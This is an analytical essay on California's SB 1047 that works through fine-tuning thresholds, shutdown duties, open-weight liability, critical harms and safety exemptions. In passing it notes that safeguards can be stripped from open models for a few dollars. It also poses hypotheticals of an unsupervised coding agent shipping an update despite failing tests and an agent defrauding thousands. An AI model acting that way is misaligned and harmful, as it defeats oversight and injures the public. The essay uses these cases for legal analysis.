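Because the threshold was fixed, the developer of a model trained with 10^26 operations would have remained responsible until someone added 30 per cent more computing, while the developer of a model trained with ten times as many operations could have handed over responsibility after an addition of 3 per cent. This makes the threshold hard to defend as a measure of who did most of the work, but a fine-tuner can apply it without knowing anything about how the original was made.

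At these prices, the new cost test did not change who counted as a developer, because $10 million would have bought only about 7×10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold. The test would have started to exempt companies that reached that threshold once the same chips rented for less than about $0.48 an hour.

The August amendments also dealt with models that several parties had fine-tuned in turn. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may not know how much fine-tuning it has already had. According to Calvin, the amendments made clear that a person became a developer only by doing the whole threshold amount of fine-tuning themselves. If one company fine-tuned a covered model with 2×10^25 operations, at a cost of about $28 million, and another company then fine-tuned the result by the same amount, neither would have become a developer. Calvin expected the common law to stop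 companies from deliberately splitting up a run to avoid the threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had complained to Wiener about fine-tuning on 2 August, shortly before these changes. The firm claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning at any cost, overlooking the compute threshold it quoted in the next paragraph. It also wrote, wrongly, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The bill set no minimum for making a derivative, but only developers had duties, and a small fine-tuner was not a developer.

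The firm also argued that at least three existing models exceeded 3×10^25 operations, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4. It took this as a sign that the bill would soon cover many startups. But the firm was counting the total compute used to train these models, while the 3×10^25 threshold applied to the compute used to fine-tune a covered model.

### A gap in the enrolled text

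The August amendments seem to have introduced a serious drafting error. The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defines a covered model derivative as an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", a copy combined with other software, or a copy fine-tuned using no more than 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million to create a new covered model, so a copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less fits neither definition.

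| Computing used for fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3×10^25 operations | Neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative | Covered model derivative; the original developer answers for it |
| 3×10^25 operations or more | Neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative | New covered model; the fine-tuner answers for it |

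Under the June definitions, a fine-tuned copy was either a derivative, if the fine-tuning used less than 3×10^25 operations, or a new covered model. In August the drafters added the same minimum cost to both definitions. This kept small fine-tuners' copies from counting as new covered models, as Calvin said it should, but it also excluded every cheaper fine-tune from the definition of a derivative. The drafters probably meant a copy to remain a derivative if it fell below either the compute threshold or the cost threshold.

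At $2 per chip-hour, the gap would have included every fine-tuning run below about 7×10^24 operations, including the run costing less than $2 that could begin to change a model's behaviour. The gap would also have widened as computing became cheaper. Mowshowitz expected 3×10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. At that price, no run of up to 3×10^25 operations could cost more than $10 million, so the clause on fine-tuned derivatives would have covered nothing unless the state raised the compute figure.

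Several careful readers described the bill as if the gap did not exist. Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tunes costing less than $10 million remained the original developer's responsibility. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's guide to the vetoed bill, describes derivatives as including copies of covered models "whether or not they have been modified". Pillsbury, another law firm, listed fine-tuned covered models among the derivatives without mentioning the cost condition. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines the term as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Their agreement suggests this was the natural reading of the bill, and a court might have taken it as evidence of what the Legislature meant.

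The developer would still have had to consider the $2 attack whether or not the resulting copy was a derivative, because the bill required its tests to address post-training modifications, including fine-tuning at any price and the removal of safeguards.

The ban on dangerous releases would also have helped, and might have made the gap almost harmless for open-weight models. It applied if there was an unreasonable risk that the covered model itself would "materially enable" a critical harm. If anyone could alter a published model for $2 so that it gave advice on weapons, the state could have argued that the original enabled whatever the altered copy did.

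It would have been less useful for copies on the developer's own servers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, and these customers rarely spend close to $10 million. The duties to shut down derivatives and report incidents involving them depended on the definition. On a literal reading, a developer could have shut down its covered model and left thousands of customers' fine-tuned versions running.

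The state could have made two textual arguments against that result. It could have argued that a fine-tuned copy in ordinary use has normally been combined with other software, which makes it a derivative under a separate clause. It could also have argued that the copy contains all the original training, so it is itself a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. But if either argument were right, the special rules for fine-tuned copies would have had almost no purpose, and courts are reluctant to read a statute that way.

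A better argument would have started from the bill's purpose. The California Legislature had called for the bill to be construed liberally, and nothing in Calvin's account suggests that the $10 million test was meant to release original developers from responsibility. A court would probably have filled the gap on that basis. A company facing a large penalty would still have had a credible argument that the Legislature wrote "exceeds" and that courts should not replace it with the opposite.

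### "Full shutdown" and the copies a developer controls

The shutdown requirement, which critics called a "kill switch", caused more alarm than any other rule about copies. The May text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". Read literally, that included the computers of strangers who had downloaded the weights. Brookings later wrote that the versions before 20 June had unambiguously required the developer to control the model, but the wording of the May text does not support this.

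On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It also added an exception for models obtained under a licence that was neither granted case by case nor negotiated separately. This seems to describe an ordinary open-weight licence, which anyone can accept on the same terms. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and insufficient. It argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, which would hinder open release.

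The Assembly committee responded with a simpler definition. From 20 June, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, or all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. The committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model rather than into the weights, and assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain a switch.

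The new wording made the shutdown duty depend on the developer's control only for derivatives. Wiener's letter of 1 July to the startup accelerator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), called it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the duty applied to every covered model, controlled or not. Wiener had the better reading of the whole definition, since a downloaded copy was an unmodified copy and therefore a derivative. But the firm was right that the phrase "a covered model" was not limited to models the developer controlled, and Brookings agreed that the wording was ambiguous.

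Fei-Fei Li made the best-known version of the objection during this period. According to Brookings, she claimed that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control models after releasing them. Brookings declined to classify this as a plain misrepresentation, because the June text did contain the flaw. The August amendments corrected it by adding "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model". They also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following", so a developer could no longer argue that being able to stop training was enough to comply.

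Some objections to the shutdown requirement concerned models that stayed under the developer's control. Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, warned Wiener on 7 August that no entrepreneur would build a product on a system its developer could turn off at any time, although startups already build on closed models, which the companies running them can withdraw. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. The more serious worry was that the state might force a shutdown. In August, according to Calvin, Wiener removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as court remedies, but courts could still have granted injunctions.

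Andreessen Horowitz also compared kill switches to back doors in encryption, which criminals can find and use. This would be a good argument against a hidden command in the weights, but it is much weaker against a company's ability to turn off its own servers, which was enough to satisfy the final text. The firm added that every developer would need a switch because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. Developers can usually estimate compute and cost in advance, so this would have been a problem only for developers close to the thresholds.

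The final definition answered Li's objection by giving up some of the safety the shutdown duty was meant to provide. Mowshowitz argued that, contrary to what critics said, the bill favored open-weight developers, because it gave them an exemption that developers of closed models did not get. If an open-weight model became dangerous after release, the bill would not have required anyone to stop the copies already in circulation, and probably no one could have. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went further when it amended SB 53 in 2025, asking developers only to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control.

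### Open weights and the duty of care

Publishing weights remained legally risky after the meaning of shutdown was settled. Under the final text, as AGORA reproduces it, developers still had to take reasonable care over safeguards and could not make unreasonably risky releases. Brookings acknowledged that this would make it harder to openly release models with dangerous capabilities, because a jury might find that publishing one without restriction was careless. People could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50.

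Suppose a covered model could give real help with making a biological weapon, but its developer has trained it to refuse. If the developer keeps the weights, it can also monitor requests, block suspicious customers and correct the model when someone finds a way around the refusals. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer do any of this, and someone else can remove the refusals for a few dollars. The same model might therefore pass the test if its weights are kept private but fail if they are published. A model without the dangerous ability could pass either way, as long as cheap fine-tuning did not add it.

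Industry groups had objected to this from the start. In May, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, published a coalition letter criticising the early definition of "hazardous capability", which included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. In August, the National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (NVCA, 2024) complained that developers would have to certify a model as free of hazards "even if someone removes all the protections". The letter quoted a standard that the Legislature had already replaced in June, and the bill did not require certainty. But the letter was correct that developers had to consider what would happen when someone removed the protections. This is unavoidable for an open-weight model, because any user can remove its refusals, so testing the refusals alone is not enough.

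Lofgren predicted that downstream liability would lead companies to stop releasing open models, which would hurt the small firms that depend on them. She cited a federal report from the previous month in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks. That advice supports her position on the models of 2024, but it is weaker evidence about covered models, which would be larger than any open model then available.

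Wiener denied that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases. He was right about models without dangerous abilities, although even their developers would have had to pay for testing and audits. The bill might well have effectively banned publishing the weights of a model that could help cause mass casualties once someone had stripped its safeguards, and that was reasonable for a law about catastrophes. The hardest cases were models whose test results were unclear. A cautious company might have kept such a model closed even if a court would later have approved its release, and it would also have had a commercial reason to do so.

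It is also uncertain how much of this burden was new. Brookings pointed out that the bill mattered to open release only to the extent that existing injury law did not already require similar care. Calvin added that a developer would not have been liable for a harm if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model without the developer's help. Both points narrow the objection, but no court had yet decided how ordinary negligence law applied to someone who publishes weights, so a company could not know how much either point would protect it.

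In a letter published on 8 August, Mozilla (2024) accepted that safe AI was a shared responsibility but asked for that responsibility to be allocated in a tailored and proportionate way. The final bill fell short of that standard in one respect. A company could have spent $5 million turning an open-weight covered model into one that refused no requests, and advertised it for that purpose, without owing any of a developer's duties under SB 1047. Other laws might have applied to that company, but SB 1047 would have placed the duty to prevent the harm on the developer who published the original model.

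## Critical harms and what it means for a model to enable one

Under SB 1047, whoever was responsible for a copy of a model would have had to guard against only a short list of disasters. The California Legislature's enrolled text lists four kinds of critical harm and three exclusions. A harm on the list counts only if a covered model or covered model derivative "caused or materially enabled" it, and most of the difficult questions concern those words.

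### The four kinds of harm

The weapons clause applies when someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and mass casualties result. If police arrested a terrorist who had made a nerve agent with a model's help but had not yet used it, no critical harm would have occurred, though the arrest would have been strong evidence that the model posed an unreasonable risk of one. The clause also requires mass casualties however large the financial damage is. A radiological bomb that killed three people and made a financial district unusable for years could cost tens of billions of dollars without meeting the clause.

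The bill never gives a number for "mass casualties". Casualties ordinarily include the injured, and counting them can change the total enormously. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The $500 million threshold, which appears beside the phrase in two other clauses, gives a rough idea of the intended scale. When US agencies weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation, they commonly value preventing one death at somewhat over $10 million, so $500 million is comparable to 40 or 50 deaths. SB 53 later used a figure of more than 50 people. A developer doesn't need a number to test whether its model could help start a pandemic, but whether a smaller attack qualifies could depend on one.

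The cyberattack clause requires mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The model must either conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it, so a general lesson in network security would not count. It is less clear whether the clause covers a model that discovers an unknown flaw but leaves a human to work out how to exploit it. Under the bill, a system is critical infrastructure if its destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A large bank's payment network could qualify, but a power grid in Europe probably could not, however much damage the attack caused, because losing it would have little effect in California.

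The most elaborate clause covers crimes by a model. The model must act with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and its conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss. If a human did the same thing, it would have to be a crime under California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or the crime of soliciting or assisting such a crime. The harm must again reach mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The clause would not apply to a gang that used a model to write scam emails but chose every victim and approved every message, however much it stole, because people would be supervising the model closely.

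Finally, a catch-all category covers other grave harms to public safety and security that are "of comparable severity" to the rest. The radiological bomb would probably fall into this category.

The drafters kept these four categories throughout but changed much of their content. The table's March column follows the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, and its June column follows the amendments of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

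| | 20 March 2024 | 20 June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Mass casualties | Mass casualties | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or $500 million; the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions |
| Crimes by a model | $500 million of damage; the model acts autonomously; any crime | Mass casualties or $500 million; the model acts autonomously; serious or violent felonies only | Mass casualties or $500 million; limited human oversight; crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
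| Catch-all | Comparably severe threats | Comparably severe harms | Comparably severe harms |
| Required link to the model | Enabled, in a way "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | Caused or enabled | Caused or materially enabled |
| Exemption for information | None | Publicly accessible | Reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person |

Until 20 June, the clauses on cyberattacks and crimes counted only monetary damage. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of patients, but did $100 million of damage, would probably have qualified as a critical harm only under the catch-all clause.

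### From hazardous capability to critical harm

Early versions of the bill used the term "hazardous capability" for a covered model's capability "to be used to enable" one of the listed harms. They defined critical harm by referring back to that list. The Assembly committee noticed that the bill alternated between the two terms and rewrote it to use only "critical harm."

A model can be capable of enabling a harm without being likely to do so. For example, if a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but ran only on its developer's servers, behind filters that reliably blocked such requests, the risk that it would contribute to a mass poisoning might be very small. The early texts allowed for this at release, since they barred a release only if an unreasonable risk remained. But they based the limited duty exemption on capability, so such a model could not have qualified for it, however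 well guarded it was.

Later wording went further in the same direction. The committee's summary of its June amendments described a ban on releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final text uses "will" instead. A developer can test what a model is able to do, but what it will do also depends on its users and safeguards. The final bill covered both by requiring developers to assess a model's capabilities first and then the risk of releasing it.

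The August amendments changed "enabled" to "materially enabled". Under the earlier wording, a model might have enabled an attack by translating the attacker's train timetable. "Materially" excludes such trivial help, but the bill does not define the word, and much of the help that a model gives is neither trivial nor decisive. For example, lawyers could dispute whether a model materially enabled an attack if it saved a competent chemist two weeks in a year-long project.

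Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, said the change kept to the background rules of ordinary injury law. The final text also excludes harms that the developer's own "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model did not cause or materially enable. The state must therefore connect the harm to something the developer did as well as to the model. The list includes "storage" because a developer could enable harm without releasing the model, for example if thieves stole the weights from a badly protected server and used them in an attack.

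SB 1047 also excluded harms caused by a larger system that included a covered model, if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. For example, if a company used a covered model to write the menus of a drone's control panel, and the drone's separate targeting program killed people, the model's developer would not have been responsible under the bill.

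### The comparison with a world without the model

To decide whether a model enabled a harm, a court has to consider what would have happened without the model. Until June, the bill made this comparison explicit by treating a capability as hazardous only if the harm it enabled would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without access to "a covered model".

The drafters wrote "a covered model" rather than "the model", so the comparison was with having no covered model at all. A developer therefore could not excuse its own product by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. But the drafters did not specify for whom the harm had to be more difficult to cause. A state weapons laboratory could make a chemical weapon about as easily without an AI model, while a first-year chemistry student might be unable to do it without the model.

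The Assembly committee raised a different objection, suggesting that an autonomous robot's stabbing spree might fall outside the bill because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". One could also argue that this kind of harm is impossible without a model, since nobody can use a kitchen knife to bring about an attack that no human intended. Still, the wording would have let a defendant make the committee's argument about this and many other physical acts that people can also perform.

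According to the committee, Wiener and the sponsors had meant the test to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the test with an exemption for harms caused or enabled by information from a model if the information was "otherwise publicly accessible". It admitted that the exemption was imperfect. The exemption would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for most of what their users post. It also did not address information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

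In August, Wiener narrowed the exemption to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Excluding covered models only partly addressed the committee's concern about other AI systems. A developer could still have cited a free model below the compute threshold, such as one trained with 5×10^25 operations, if it gave the same dangerous advice. SB 53's exemption excludes all foundation models as alternative sources, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

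The old test and the new exemption excuse different harms. The difficulty test would have excused any harm that people could cause almost as easily by other means, including harms from a model's own actions. If an expert criminal group had used a model to carry out a cyberattack that the group was able to carry out itself, the developer would have had a defence. The information exemption would not protect the developer in that case, because the model did more than supply information. It does excuse advice that anyone could find, even if the model explained it, answered follow-up questions and made the attacker much more likely to succeed. Under the difficulty test, that extra help could have made the developer responsible.

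The word "materially" kept part of the old comparison, because a court can hardly decide whether help was material without considering what the attacker could have done alone.

### Four cases under the final text

Suppose a covered model controls a household robot that stabs eight people with a knife before someone stops it. The information exemption is irrelevant because the harm came from an action. The robot acted with little supervision, and a human who did the same would have committed a serious crime. The remaining question is whether eight casualties count as "mass" casualties. They may in everyday speech, but a court would probably require more because the bill treats mass casualties as equivalent to $500 million of damage. If the same fault made 500 robots attack on the same day, the harm would easily meet the definition.

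The committee's example was therefore weak for its purpose. Under the June 5 text, the clause on crimes by a model still required $500 million of damage, so the spree would not have qualified even without the difficulty test. The committee's amendments removed that test and added mass casualties, but an attack by a single robot would still have been too small to qualify. The attack would have mattered mainly as a warning, because a developer that learned of it would have had good reason to think that its model posed an unreasonable risk of something larger.

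A weapon recipe is a harder case. Suppose a model combines details from dozens of specialist papers into a working plan for a biological weapon, and someone uses it to kill hundreds of people. Nobody had published the plan before, but under the June exemption the developer could have argued that the information was "publicly accessible" because each detail was in a public paper. Calvin writes that the August wording rules out this argument, and gives the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers as an example of what would count as a critical harm.

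The words of the bill support him, though less clearly than he suggests. An ordinary person can download an open-access paper without understanding it, so a defendant would have argued that "accessible" means obtainable. But on that reading the reference to an ordinary person would add very little, since anyone can download the file. A court would more likely have asked whether an ordinary person could have found the plan in a usable form, which they could not. The state would then have had to show that the plan materially enabled the attack, which would have depended on how much laboratory skill the attacker already had.

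The third case is an accident. An AI coding agent, working with nobody checking its changes, sends out a faulty software update that disables computers at airlines, banks and hospitals and costs $1 billion. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a similar outage in July 2024, while the Legislature was considering the bill. The cyberattack clause does not apply, because a mistake is not an attack. The clause on crimes requires property damage or property loss, and most of the cost of an outage is lost business.

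That clause also raises the question of how to judge a machine's mental state. Under the California Legislature's text of 5 June, a court had to imagine a human who did the same thing "with the necessary mental state". This could have led to absurd results for accidents, because a court that had to assume a guilty mind would treat an innocent error as sabotage. The final text dropped the phrase, so a court would more naturally have imagined a human engineer who made the same mistake for the same reasons, and such an engineer would rarely be prosecuted. The answer could change if the agent's records showed that it had seen its tests fail and sent out the update anyway, which in a human would look like recklessness.

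The state's best argument would have relied on the catch-all. A billion dollars is twice the threshold, and the catch-all compares other harms with the listed ones only by severity. The company would have replied that general words at the end of a list normally cover only things similar to those listed, which here all involve weapons, attacks or crimes. The company would probably have won if the outage had mainly delayed flights and payments. If ambulances had failed to reach patients and many had died, the state would have had a reasonable case that this was a grave harm to public safety.

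In the last case, an agent that its owner has left running defrauds 20,000 people of an average of $30,000 each, for a total of $600 million. Each theft is a crime that requires intent, and the agent acts with little supervision. The June version would not have covered this case, because ordinary fraud is not on California's lists of serious and violent felonies. The final version is broader and probably does.

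A defendant would have had two weak arguments against adding up the losses. The first is that the cyberattack clause mentions a "series" of attacks, while the clause on crimes refers to "a crime", in the singular. But a single agent following a single scheme is engaging in one course of conduct, and California already lets prosecutors add together thefts committed under one plan. The second is that the threshold refers to $500 million of "damage", and money that changes hands is lost rather than damaged. But the clause lists property loss among the results that qualify, which would be pointless if such losses could never count toward the total.

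It would have been much less certain that the losses could be added together if the frauds had no common plan. If 20,000 customers had each run their own copy of the model and each copy had stolen $30,000, the public would have lost the same amount, but the state would have had to argue that separate copies with separate owners were still "an artificial intelligence model engaging in conduct".

### The objection to the catch-all

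In July 2024, Anthropic asked the Legislature to remove a clause it called a "vague catch-all", but the Legislature kept it. In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz called the whole bill "troublingly vague".

The objection is strongest for testing. A developer can design a test for help with nerve agents or for attacks on a power grid, but not for harms the law does not name. The clause is easier to defend as a way to judge events that have already happened. The radiological bomb shows why the drafters wanted it, since the specific clauses omit some harms at least as serious as those they include. The requirement of comparable severity also keeps the clause from applying to ordinary misconduct. The clause could have been more useful and less burdensome if the bill had excused developers from testing for harms that no reasonable expert had yet identified. The final text did some of this indirectly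 by requiring developers to take reasonable care, not to foresee everything.

Anthropic also wanted to exclude military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives, so that a company would not be liable for the government's authorised use of force. The final text has no such exclusion, but other parts of the definition exclude some of the same operations. A lawful military strike would not be a crime if a human carried it out, and most foreign targets of a military cyberattack would have too little effect on California to count as critical infrastructure. SB 53 expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

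### Whether the harms were hypothetical

Other opponents accepted that these events would be terrible but doubted that AI would cause them. In her August 2024 letter, Lofgren wrote that the bill focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable problems such as misinformation and discrimination. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties or weapons. She also argued that developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause a critical harm.

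*SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice, called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model to cause a mass casualty event. It also quoted academic research concluding that large language models cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, and so pose no existential threat.

Wiener replied to Lofgren four days after her letter. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he insisted that the bill was about "very tangible" dangers, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He cited recent reporting on biological weapons, including an expert who had tested one model intensively and found that such tools had gone from useless to "quite good" within a year. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical,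 biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a potential threat from their own models. For the problems Lofgren thought he was neglecting, he pointed to nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and related subjects.

NetChoice was right that no such disasters were on record in 2024, but this was weak evidence about the models SB 1047 covered, which were larger than any then in existence. Wiener's evidence was also limited, since it consisted mostly of expert predictions and companies' own warnings. Anthropic took a position between the two. In its letter, it called the catastrophes "still hypothetical" but thought it very likely that models would soon be capable of them. It used the uncertainty to argue about how the state should enforce the law rather than whether to have one.

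Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary even if the dangers were real, because federal law already punishes people who make weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Those laws apply to the attacker, so they do little about a developer that carelessly supplies the means, and there may be nobody to punish if a model commits the crime without being asked to.

By the end of 2026, AI models were far better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems than when the Legislature debated the bill. Breaking into a network is only the first step toward $500 million of damage, but the trend makes the cyberattack clause look like a reasonable precaution.

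The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. In the recipe case, a developer could use this result to argue that a written plan does not materially enable an attack by someone who lacks practical skill. The argument would be weaker if the attacker were a trained biologist or the model were newer than those in the trial.

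## Reasonable assurance and the demand to judge safety before training

The early versions of SB 1047 asked developers to consider, before training began and so before the model could be tested, whether it could enable a critical harm. A developer that could rule this out was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Opponents said this would force companies to prove the impossible and could send their staff to jail for mistakes. Brookings lists both claims among the most significant misrepresentations of the bill.

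### How a developer earned the exemption

Under the bill as introduced in February 2024, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. In the 16 April text, the drafters renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and made the assessment optional by changing "shall" to "may".

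With no model to test, the developer had to compare its planned model with a reference model, either an obviously harmless one that the bill did not cover or a covered one that was already exempt. To qualify for the exemption, the planned model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. A developer that did not get the exemption before training had to test its model afterward and reconsider whether it qualified.

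| Stage | The developer could rule out a hazardous capability | The developer could not |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | It certified its reasons to the Frontier Model Division and could train without the bill's safeguards | It set up cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety and security protocol, then trained the model unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained |
| After training and testing | It certified its reasons, test methods and results, and most remaining duties ended | It added reasonable safeguards before release, certified its compliance every year, and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained |

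A developer that did not qualify for the exemption therefore had more work to do, but could still train its model. Exempt developers kept a few duties, such as reporting certain safety incidents.

The exemption required a "reasonable margin for safety", but the bill did not specify how wide the margin had to be. Suppose experts agree that a model scoring 60 on some test of weapons knowledge could give real help to an attacker. A model that scored 57 would lack the hazardous capability, but it might still fail to qualify because it came close. The developer also had to allow for changes after training, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. If they could raise a model's score from 45 to 57, the developer had to judge the model by the higher score.

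In the text of 5 June, the drafters replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", a phrase that the bill had used for the safety and security protocol since February. The exemption still depended on benchmarks that the same amendments had deleted from the definition of a covered model. The amendments also introduced a circularity, because a model qualified for the exemption by lacking a hazardous capability, and whether it had one now depended on what people could do without access to models that did not qualify.

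The Legislature removed the parts of this design at different times.

| Part of the design | In the bill from | Removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to consider before training whether the model was safe | 7 February | Optional from 16 April |
| "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | 7 February | 5 June, by "reasonable assurance" |
| Positive safety determination, later the limited duty exemption | 7 February | 20 June |
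| Rule against starting to train while an unreasonable risk remained | 7 February | 20 June |
| Specific tests chosen before training | 7 February | 19 August |
| "Reasonable assurance" | 7 February for the protocol, 5 June for the exemption | 19 August, by "reasonable care" |
| Penalty of perjury | 7 February, extended on 16 April | 19 August |

### Honest mistakes about safety

A developer that predicted a model's abilities before training would sometimes be wrong. The February rules on the determination made no allowance for this. Under the March amendments, a developer that made a good-faith error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had put the required safeguards in place.

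The thirty-day deadline was short compared with the time testing could take. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. A developer working at that pace could easily have found its error after the deadline.

Under a separate rule, a developer would have lost the exemption's protection if its determination that a model qualified had been unreasonable. A determination was unreasonable if the developer reached the wrong answer because it had ignored foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if a federal standards body, the Frontier Model Division, certain testing organisations or another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release.

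This protected a developer from blame for a danger that nobody had yet discovered. But the bill did not require that another developer's discovery be public, so under a literal reading, a company could have lost its exemption because of a test result that a rival had kept secret.

### The Chamber of Commerce's catch-22

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the design would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. It called the problem "a perpetual catch-22", in a passage that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in its April analysis. The argument has three premises:

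1. A developer can make the safety determination only by testing the model.
2. A developer can test the model only after training it.
3. A developer may not train the model until it has made the determination.

If all three were true, nobody could have trained a covered model. The committee replied that the last premise was false. The bill required a developer to "determine whether it can make" a positive safety determination, and the developer was free to conclude that it could not. The committee thought most developers would probably reach that conclusion, and they could then train their models under the safeguards. From 16 April, developers could train under the safeguards without first considering whether they could make a positive safety determination.

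Under the bill, a developer had to either certify before training that a model was free of hazardous capabilities or put many safeguards in place before training. Opponents often left out this choice. CalChamber (2024) told its readers on 5 April that the bill would require developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training". Andreessen Horowitz introduced its interview *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* by saying that developers would have to do both.

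The premise about testing was also too strong, because the comparison with a reference model required a forecast, not a test. A company several years behind its rivals could have made that forecast with some confidence. But the premise was nearly true for the first companies to train a covered model. With no exempt covered model to use as a reference, they would have needed a smaller model that was both better than their own and obviously harmless.

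So the exemption would rarely have helped leading developers before training. That is a fair criticism of the exemption, but it does not show that the bill banned training.

A better version of the argument would have focused on two requirements for developers without the exemption. The first barred them from starting to train while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, so they had to judge a model that did not yet exist. They could have met this requirement by planning strong security and keeping the model in-house until they had tested it, because the rule concerned the remaining risk, not just the model's abilities. The second required the protocol to identify, before training, specific tests and the results that would be good enough. This was harder to defend, since developers often learn what to test for by working with the model. Wiener conceded the point in August, and the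 amended bill instead required developers to record their tests before deployment because, as Calvin explains, testing "can be an iterative process".

### Why the Assembly committee abolished the exemption

When the Chamber repeated its argument in June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was more receptive. The committee found it confusing to ask for an assessment before a model existed, and agreed that this put developers "in an impossible position". Its analysis did not mention the Senate committee's answer to the argument, although the assessment had become optional since then.

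The committee also reasoned that exempting some advanced models made little sense when the bill treated all those above a certain level of compute as inherently risky. It abolished the exemption, so every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess its model's risks. This made the bill stricter, although the Chamber had complained that developers could not obtain the exemption.

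The difficulty of judging an untrained model was a good reason to abolish the pre-training exemption. It did not justify abolishing the post-training exemption, because by then the developer would have had test results. The committee's other reason depends on what the compute threshold was for. If the threshold only identified models that needed examination, a developer that had examined its model thoroughly and found nothing dangerous could reasonably ask to be released from some of the remaining duties. *Thoughts on SB 1047* objected to the change for a similar reason, concluding that it made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

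The June change would have hurt companies behind the frontier most. Suppose the leading models of 2029 took 10^28 operations to train, and a smaller company spent $120 million training a model with 2×10^26. Under the May text, the company might have qualified for an exemption by comparing its model with a better one that was already exempt. After June, it would have needed a full protocol and an outside audit unless the regulator had raised the compute threshold.

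But the exemption relied heavily on the developer's own word. A company that found its model harmless would have saved a lot of money, and nobody outside the company had to check the finding before it took effect. The committee could have kept the post-training exemption and required an independent auditor to confirm the developer's finding. This would have dealt with the catch-22 and most of the danger of self-certification.

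### Whether developers had to "prove" safety

According to R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, the limited duty exemption would have required developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused" for harmful purposes. Other opponents wrote that developers would have to "prove" or "certify" that no possible use of a model would cause a catastrophe. A group of Caltech researchers called this "virtually impossible".

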